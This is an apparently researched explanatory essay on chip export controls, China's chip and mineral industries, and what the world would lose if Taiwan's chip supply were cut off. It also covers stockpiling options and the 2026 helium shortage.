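Huawei designs China's leading accelerators, the Ascend series. Its 3 percent share of the AI computing power shipped worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 was roughly 140,000 H100 equivalents. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but calculates at the same speed, so the chips waiting in Hong Kong equaled more than a year of Huawei's shipments at that rate. Huawei has probably expanded since, and the estimate leaves out smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon.

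Much of the public evidence on what limits Huawei dates from 2025. Early that year the Financial Times reported that about 40 percent of Huawei's newest accelerators worked, up from 20 percent a year before, so its manufacturers were learning quickly from a poor start. SMIC has no EUV machines, so it has to print the finest layers in several passes, and each pass adds cost and more chance of error. In late 2025 TechInsights examined a Huawei phone chip and found that SMIC had improved on its 7-nanometer process but was still well behind the 5-nanometer process TSMC introduced in 2020.

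Memory may be the tighter limit. The United States barred exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, and Huawei had to draw on stocks it had bought earlier. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, was aiming to produce HBM3, the generation used in the H100, in 2026.

China is furthest behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, and people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. ASML needed almost two decades to go from its first prototype to commercial production. The Chinese team already knows that the method works and reportedly includes former ASML engineers, but China would have to replace the specialized suppliers that helped ASML.

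### Did the controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Chinese executives provide some of the best evidence that the controls hurt. Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying that his company's problem had always been the bans on advanced chips, not money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China," according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The same article describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. Companies would have little reason to rent chips abroad or risk smuggling them if Huawei could supply enough good ones.

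The indirect trade in Nvidia chips to China was probably several times as large as Nvidia's direct sales there, which were running at less than $10 billion a year. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-center revenue next year, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. That forecast is rough and may include sales to data centers with few Chinese customers.

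Crediting the controls with preserving an American lead requires knowing how much computing power China would have had without them. The United States would probably have been ahead anyway. Four American companies were spending $320 billion in 2025, while AI spending in all of China was about $98 billion, according to Phenomenal World. The controls could explain some of that difference, since a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips it wants has less reason to build data centers, but nobody has measured how much.

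Phenomenal World argues that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. In its account, either the ban kept American chips from DeepSeek, which then did well without them, or DeepSeek got the chips and the ban failed. This leaves out the most likely possibility, that DeepSeek had some American chips, wanted many more and learned to do more with the ones it had. DeepSeek's models are also evidence about software, and only weak evidence about whether China is getting better at making chips.

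To show that cutting off supply helped build a rival in chipmaking, we need evidence that Chinese producers improved faster than they would have without the restrictions. Their progress since 2022 is not enough, because China had been investing heavily in the industry through state chip funds since 2014. The change in who buys Chinese chips is stronger evidence. Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to try Chinese accelerators while they could get Nvidia's. Once they could not count on Nvidia, they had to help Huawei and others find the faults in their chips.

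The H200 episode tested the opposite policy. Business figures close to Trump contend that selling China good American chips weakens Beijing's incentive to learn to make them, according to *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026). Washington offered the chips, but Beijing kept most of them out, which protected Huawei from competition as American controls had until then. Chinese officials had wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022, but they probably would not have turned away so many chips that their own companies wanted if Washington had not already cut off supply several times. Relaxing the controls now would probably not undo the effect of those cutoffs.

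The rental loophole weakened both effects. It gave Chinese AI developers computing power that the controls were meant to deny them, and it drew away customers who might have bought from Huawei. If Washington enforces the new rule strictly, developers will lose more of that computing power and Huawei will gain more customers. The case for controlling chipmaking tools is stronger than the case for controlling chips, because customers can give Huawei more orders but can't do much to speed up the development of a Chinese EUV machine.

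### A thousandth of the cost of a chip

China has a near-monopoly on gallium, a metal that refineries recover as a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminum. Gallium is used in lasers and in chips for radar, radio and power supplies, though the processors in AI accelerators are mostly silicon. China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned their export to the United States in retaliation for new American chip controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

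Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China's suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports to the United States now runs to January 27, 2027. Exporters still need licenses, and a ban on sales to the American military or for military purposes remains in force. China has also restricted exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, catalysts and optics. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China's mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war.

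It may seem odd that metals worth so little can have such an effect. *Artificial Intelligence* explains why with a standard result from economics: when an input's price rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Suppose that gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip and its price goes up tenfold:

new cost = 99.9% + (10 × 0.1%) = 100.9% of the old cost

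The chip costs 0.9 percent more, which its maker would hardly notice. But without gallium, the maker can't produce the chip at any price. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, the roughly 909 tonnes of primary gallium the world produced in 2025 would cost about $0.9 billion, less than Nvidia now takes in on an average day.

Unlike gallium, accelerators are the most expensive part of an AI data center, so their price matters as well as their availability. If chips make up half the cost of a data center and a smuggler charges 50 percent extra for them, the whole project costs 25 percent more. American controls can therefore do some harm even when smugglers evade them, whereas a gallium ban does very little if enough metal still gets through.

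### What happens to new suppliers when prices fall?

A lost supply of gallium should be easy to replace. An alumina refinery needs only some extra equipment to recover gallium, and Western refineries make about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing ore streams could supply five times current production.

Yet China still made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, two years after it began to restrict exports. Sharma's *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw* reports that China's ban on exports to the United States sent buyers to suppliers in Europe and Southeast Asia. Given China's share, much of what they bought must have been recycled metal, old stock or gallium that originally came from China. Western governments have funded projects to make gallium and germanium, but in November 2025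 Tom's Hardware, in *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*, expected none of them to reach large-scale production within a year.

Investors have good reason to hesitate. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. A new producer has to plan for two very different prices, depending on whether China allows exports. Extending the suspension for a couple of months at a time makes the decision to invest harder, because it keeps buyers nervous without giving a new producer the lasting high price it would need.

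In 2010, China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, then halted shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices peaked in 2011 at between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and fell over the next few years. The American company Molycorp spent heavily to reopen the Mountain Pass mine in California, then went bankrupt in 2015. The mine restarted in 2018 under new owners, including a Chinese company with a minority stake. The Australian company Lynas opened a processing plant in Malaysia in 2013 and survived the slump with the help of loans from Japan, whose government wanted a supplier outside China and was willing to wait for repayment.

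Governments can pay to build a refinery or promise its owner a minimum price. *Industrial Policy and Supply Chain Bottlenecks in Critical Minerals* (Bogmans, Cuadros-Bloch and colleagues, 2026) compares these policies in a model of the rare-earth trade. In the model, using construction subsidies to raise American self-sufficiency in refining from 10 to 25 percent by 2035 would cost an estimated 141 percent of the annual value of the American rare-earth market, or 96 percent if importing countries acted together. The first figure is between $1 billion and $2 billion, at most a tenth of the price of the $20 billion fab used as an example earlier.

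In the model, price floors work equally well but cost the government more. A floor might still be worth the extra money, since a construction subsidy doesn't protect an owner if prices collapse after the plant opens. The Pentagon shares that risk at Mountain Pass, where it took a large stake and agreed to a ten-year purchase contract.

### How rare-earth users responded

Even when new suppliers fail, customers can learn to need less. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, use the 2010 restrictions to measure this. They first work out how exposed each manufacturing industry was, by adding up its use of five rare earths and giving more weight to those that are harder to replace:

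exposure = sum of (use of each element × difficulty of replacing it, from 0 to 100)

A motor maker that depends on dysprosium, which has almost no substitute, scores higher than a battery maker that could switch to lithium. Alfaro and colleagues then searched patents from around the world for rare-earth terms and used a language model to identify inventions that use these metals more efficiently or avoid them. Finally, they used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether the more exposed industries changed more after 2010 than the less exposed ones in the same place.

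Outside China, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure had 7.4 percent more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which adds up to about 3 percent over the nine years to 2018. The effect on exports was clearest in Europe and Japan, while the estimate for the United States alone was too imprecise to establish an effect. Inside China, where rare earths stayed plentiful, there was no clear effect on exports or patents.

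The link between the cutoff and the surge in patents is fairly convincing. Wind turbines and electric cars, which use rare-earth magnets, were growing quickly in the same years and could have caused the surge. But Alfaro and colleagues control for each industry's total patents, its subsidies and the demand for its exports, and they find a similar pattern when they compare each industry with its Chinese counterpart. The surge also faded after China lifted its restrictions in 2015, while the green industries kept growing.

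The study can't show that the cutoff helped these industries overall, because it compares them with less exposed industries rather than with a world in which China never restricted exports. Alfaro and colleagues use a trade model to estimate the total effect. In the model, countries outside China suffer considerable losses if technology stays fixed, but innovation removes almost all of those losses in the long run. That result depends on how easily companies in the model can redirect their research.

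Innovation did not end the dependence either. Manufacturers now use nearly 30 percent less rare earth per unit than in 2010, but they mostly haven't replaced the metals. The usual alternative magnet is about a tenth as strong as a rare-earth one. China's share of mining fell from 98 percent in 2009 to 69 percent in 2025, but the country still does about 90 percent of the processing. Fifteen years after the first cutoff, its rare-earth controls helped change American trade policy.

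DeepSeek responded to the chip controls much as the motor makers did, by finding ways to get more from a scarce input. Huawei is more like the French cotton spinners in an older study that Alfaro and colleagues cite. French regions that the Napoleonic blockade protected more from British competition built up more mechanized spinning. Huawei and its manufacturers must master a much harder technology than cotton spinning or gallium recovery, and they may never match TSMC's costs. But they have a better chance than Molycorp had of surviving the return of foreign supply, because China's home market is huge and Beijing has already shown that it will keep rival chips out.

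## Can a country insure itself against losing Taiwan's chips?

Companies that rely on Taiwan's fabs would have far less time to adapt than rare-earth users, who had years to adjust to China's restrictions. If a blockade stopped shipments, the world's chip inventories would run out within weeks, according to a Bloomberg Economics report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). Bloomberg estimates that the world would lose 62 percent of its most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31 percent of its less advanced ones. How long the shortage lasted would depend on what happened to the fabs.

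### Earthquake, blockade, destruction or seizure

Walters points out in *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy* that Taiwan is prone to earthquakes and typhoons. The fabs have held up well so far. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours and estimated its losses at under $100 million. A strong earthquake closer to its main sites could do much more damage.

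A blockade would leave the fabs standing but cut them off from customers and supplies. Taiwan also imports nearly all its fuel, so the fabs might run short of electricity. In Bloomberg's model, the blockade lasts a year, although Bloomberg expects that a real one would end or turn into a war much sooner. Fabs that had stood idle could need months to resume exports.

A war could destroy fabs even if nobody aimed at them, because many military targets are nearby. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) says that building alternative sources of chips will take decades. A single fab can be built faster than that, since TSMC's first one in Arizona took less than five years from announcement to volume production. Decades is a more plausible estimate for replacing Taiwan's whole output, because a few toolmakers would have to supply all the new machines.

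China might also capture the fabs intact but be unable to run the most advanced ones. EUV machines need parts and service from ASML, and the fabs use Japanese photoresist and American tools. Engineers might flee or refuse to work. Bloomberg suggests that Washington might extend its export controls to the island even if China took control peacefully. Older production lines would be easier to run, since Chinese fabs already use similar equipment. Nobody has captured a leading-edge fab before, so this is inference, but China could not count on getting a working TSMC.

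### What would the world lose?

Published estimates of the loss in the first year vary enormously, mostly because they describe different events.

| Estimate | Event | Loss of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War between the US and China | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) |
| Bloomberg Economics, June 2026 | The same | more than 8% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | Air and sea blockade | 5.3% |
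| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | 2.8% ($2.7 trillion) |
| Veetil and Vemmarath, 2026 | Closure of three East Asian sea passages | about 0.4% |

Bloomberg assumes that industries using chips cut production by the same percentage as their chip supply falls. In a blockade, output falls by 60 percent for advanced electronics such as phones and by 30 percent for cars and home electronics. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the cuts outside China reach 75 percent for advanced electronics and 65 percent for cars and home electronics. The model then adds the effects of lost trade and falling financial markets.

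Companies could do better than this by saving scarce chips for their most valuable products, or worse, because one missing part can stop a whole assembly line. If all production that depends on chips stopped, Bloomberg's estimate for a war would rise above 15 percent. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, which describes an earlier version of the model, names replacement chips, workarounds and inventories as a key uncertainty.

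Bloomberg's figures give a rough estimate of how much of a blockade's loss comes from chips. Industries that use chips directly produce 5.3 percent of world output, so cutting their production by 30 to 60 percent removes 1.6 to 3.2 percent of world output. The rest of the blockade's total loss, which is also 5.3 percent, comes from these industries' suppliers, tariffs and financial markets. For a war, Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* attributes 15.5 percentage points of South Korea's 23 percent loss to chips, 6 to trade and 1.5 to finance. Chips are therefore about two-thirds of South Korea's loss, though the share elsewhere may differ.

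The lower estimate for a war comes from *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026), which reports that Germany's economy would shrink by 14 percent, roughly twice as much as America's or China's. China's estimated loss thus fell from 11 percent to about 7 percent in four months, which gives some idea of how uncertain these models are. The Institute for Economics and Peace, on its site Vision of Humanity, expects a blockade to harm the world economy about half as much as Bloomberg estimates, but to harm Taiwan far more, cutting its output by nearly 40 percent instead of 12.5 percent.

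Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, get a much smaller figure because their model closes only sea passages, and Taiwan's chips leave by air. The model also lets many ships take detours. It puts the cost of closing the Strait of Hormuz at about 2.8 percent of world output, seven times its figure for Taiwan. The comparison suggests that the main economic danger in a blockade of Taiwan is losing the chips rather than the shipping lane.

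Two other widely quoted figures call for caution. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* cites Rhodium Group's estimate that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, including up to $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that use chips. Revenue counts the same part each time one company sells it to another, so the $1.6 trillion doesn't measure lost GDP. Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis in which losing Taiwan's chips cuts American output by 11 percent, well above Bloomberg's estimate of 6.6 percent for a war. The Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned the analysis in the year Congress passed the CHIPS Act.

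### Which chips are worth storing?

Governments and companies can store chips, arrange a second source, or keep spare capacity at home. Storing was the obvious choice for rubber. In 1941, storing a ton worth about $448 cost $6 a year, or 1.3 percent of its value. Field notes that moving it in and out of the warehouse cost another $120. Over four years, the total averaged about 8 percent of the rubber's value a year, before interest.

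An accelerator can sit in a warehouse without damage, but it loses value as better ones come out. If its value falls evenly over a useful life of roughly four to six years, it loses 17 to 25 percent a year. For a $35,000 GPU, that is about $5,800 to $8,750 a year.

These are accounting rates rather than market prices, and the rent on an H100 has risen during the current shortage. But higher rents also make storage more expensive, because the owner gives up that income. A $10 billion reserve would hold about 286,000 of these GPUs, equal to a tenth of the number of Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. A country that already has large data centers would gain little from the reserve, because those data centers would keep running.

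Older chips are much better suited to storage. A carmaker may use the same controller or power chip for a decade, and a sealed, dry package will keep it usable for years. Bloomberg estimates that a Taiwan crisis would put up to 1.9 million vehicles made by BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen at risk in 2026. If each vehicle contains $150 worth of Taiwanese chips, a reserve large enough for all of them would cost $285 million. Holding it would cost less than $30 million a year, assuming 10 percent for interest, storage and waste.

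Some chipmaking materials, such as gallium, also keep well, but photoresist usually expires within months, and helium escapes easily. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* reports that a transport tank can hold liquid helium for only about 45 days before it boils off, and that stored helium leaks at a rate of 0.1 to 1 percent a month.

### Second sources and spare capacity

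A second supplier can keep producing chips after a stockpile runs out. But for leading-edge chips, a customer needs a separate version of its design for Samsung or Intel, and Chatham House notes that changing chips can also mean changing and recertifying software. This work has to be done before the crisis. The second supplier also has to survive the crisis and have spare capacity. Samsung's fabs in South Korea could help in a blockade, but Bloomberg expects a war to disrupt shipping and production there too.

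Another government may also have first claim on a country's backup supply. Leonard describes an exercise in which European officials considered what would happen if Taiwan's chip exports fell by half. They thought their economies would survive, until the American and Taiwanese delegates told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips because Taiwan relies on American military support.

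A fab at home is safer from that kind of competition, and it makes more sense to run it on commercial orders than to leave it idle until a crisis. The government could move urgent work to the front of the line in an emergency, and the country would pay mainly for the higher cost of producing at home. An idle fab would cost perhaps $25 billion in the United States, or $2.5 billion a year over ten years, while its process would fall behind and its engineers would leave. A leading-edge wafer still takes about three months to make, so users would need enough stock to cover the wait.

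TSMC's Arizona fabs partly insure the United States against losing Taiwan's chips. They would be more useful if TSMC could also package all of their chips in the United States and run the fabs for a long time without help from its engineers in Taiwan.

### The helium shortage of 2026

The war in the Persian Gulf has tested how well chipmakers cope with losing an important input, helium. It carries heat away from wafers during production, and nothing else does this at a reasonable cost. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply at its Ras Laffan complex. In late February 2026 Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, and in March Iranian strikes damaged the complex. Qatar said full repairs would take at least three years, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*.

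Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because Qatar supplied nearly 88 percent of its rare gas imports in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Early in the crisis, Tom's Hardware published *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two week clock*. Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* quotes consultant Phil Kornbluth, who warned of a coming "tsunami" and noted that about 200 special helium containers were stranded.

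Other governments then made the shortage worse. Russia restricted helium exports in April, according to La Nación's *US designates helium as a critical material, citing its importance for semiconductors*, and China temporarily banned them in July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, took the ban as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last. The spot price of helium had tripled by October.

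Yet the worst of the helium shortage had not reached the chip industry by November. Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant. One supplier had rationed helium deliveries to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, but Polar had two other suppliers.

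Several kinds of insurance worked together. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that TSMC had contracts with various suppliers and large inventories, and that it recycles 80 to 90 percent of its helium. A fab that recovers 85 percent buys only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so its stock lasts almost seven times as long. American producers also increased exports by 70 percent. By July, according to customs data, the United States was the largest supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

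The American government could have contributed more if it had not sold its helium reserve in 2024. It added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026, seven months into the shortage.

The chip industry's success with helium is a poor guide to how car or phone makers would cope without Taiwan's chips. Chipmakers can use helium from Wyoming in place of helium from Qatar, but a customer can't swap a TSMC chip for one from Samsung. Chipmakers can also outbid many other users of helium, and they lost access to a third of world supply, not 62 percent. There were worries about other materials too. South Korea buys 90 percent of its imported bromine from Israel, and its government reviewed 14 materials and types of equipment whose supply depends on the Middle East.

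### How much is the insurance worth?

Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost the United States 3.2 percent of its GDP, or about $1 trillion. Suppose that a new American fab would prevent a tenth of that loss by supplying the most urgent needs. Ignoring any other benefits, the country should be willing to pay:

yearly premium = yearly chance of a blockade × $1 trillion × 10%

| Yearly chance of a blockade | Premium worth paying |
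|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.1 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion |
| 2% | $2 billion |
| 5% | $5 billion |

Industry executives say that American chips cost at least 25 percent more than Taiwanese ones, according to Newsmax. If the fab makes 240,000 wafers a year that would cost $20,000 each from Taiwan, a 25 percent premium adds $1.2 billion a year. The fab is worth that extra cost as insurance if the yearly chance of a blockade is above 1.2 percent. If the fab would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the chance has to be above 2.4 percent.

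Nobody knows the chance of a blockade that precisely. Bloomberg calls it "very low" and the chance of a war "low", without giving numbers. The fab would not be worth building if "very low" means 0.1 percent, but it probably would be if it means 2 percent.

The reserve of car chips is much easier to justify. If each unbuilt vehicle would cost the economy $10,000 in output, the reserve protects $19 billion. It is worth its $28.5 million a year if the annual chance of a cutoff is above 0.15 percent. A country can therefore start by stockpiling older chips without first settling how likely a war is.

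### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan and abroad believe that the island's chip industry is a "silicon shield". They think China would hurt itself by attacking, because its factories need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cost China 8.9 percent of its GDP, almost three times the American loss, supports the first point. In *Taiwans Chipindustrie*, Kunath (2026) agrees that China's dependence on Taiwan's best chips gives the island some protection, but says it also creates a security risk.

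The shield may not work if China's leaders care more about Taiwan than about economic losses. According to Bloomberg, Beijing might attack despite the risks if it believed Taiwan was about to declare independence. American export controls also weaken the shield. They keep China from buying many of the best chips made in Taiwan and push it to make its own, so it has less to lose if Taiwan's fabs stop.

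Dependence on Taiwan's chips can also give China leverage over other countries. Eyck Freymann of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, interviewed in *TSMC fuels the global economy and China knows it* (Chandran, 2026), regards recent supply shocks as minor compared with a serious disruption of Taiwan's chips. If he is right, China could discourage other countries from helping Taiwan by threatening such a disruption.

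It is very hard to tell how well the shield has worked. China has not invaded, but it did not invade before Taiwan had a chip industry either, and American military power gives it another reason to hold back. Chips probably make an attack less attractive in ordinary times, but they are unlikely to stop leaders who have decided they must attack.

Taiwan has long insisted that new manufacturing technology be used on the island first, which protects jobs and know-how as well as its "silicon shield". Officials have said this means keeping overseas fabs at least one generation behind, and in late 2025 some said two. Under such a rule, fabs in the United States can replace Taiwan's older chips for American buyers, but not its newest.

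The two governments' interests therefore conflict to some extent. Each fab that moves to Arizona makes the United States less vulnerable to a blockade of Taiwan and gives it slightly less reason to prevent one. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that Taiwan needs a close AI partnership with the United States to strengthen the shield. Such a partnership could be a sensible trade for Taiwan if it brings firmer military support. In any case, the shield would not disappear quickly, because TSMC expects to keep most of its newest capacity in Taiwan even after it finishes the Arizona fabs it had planned as of 2025.
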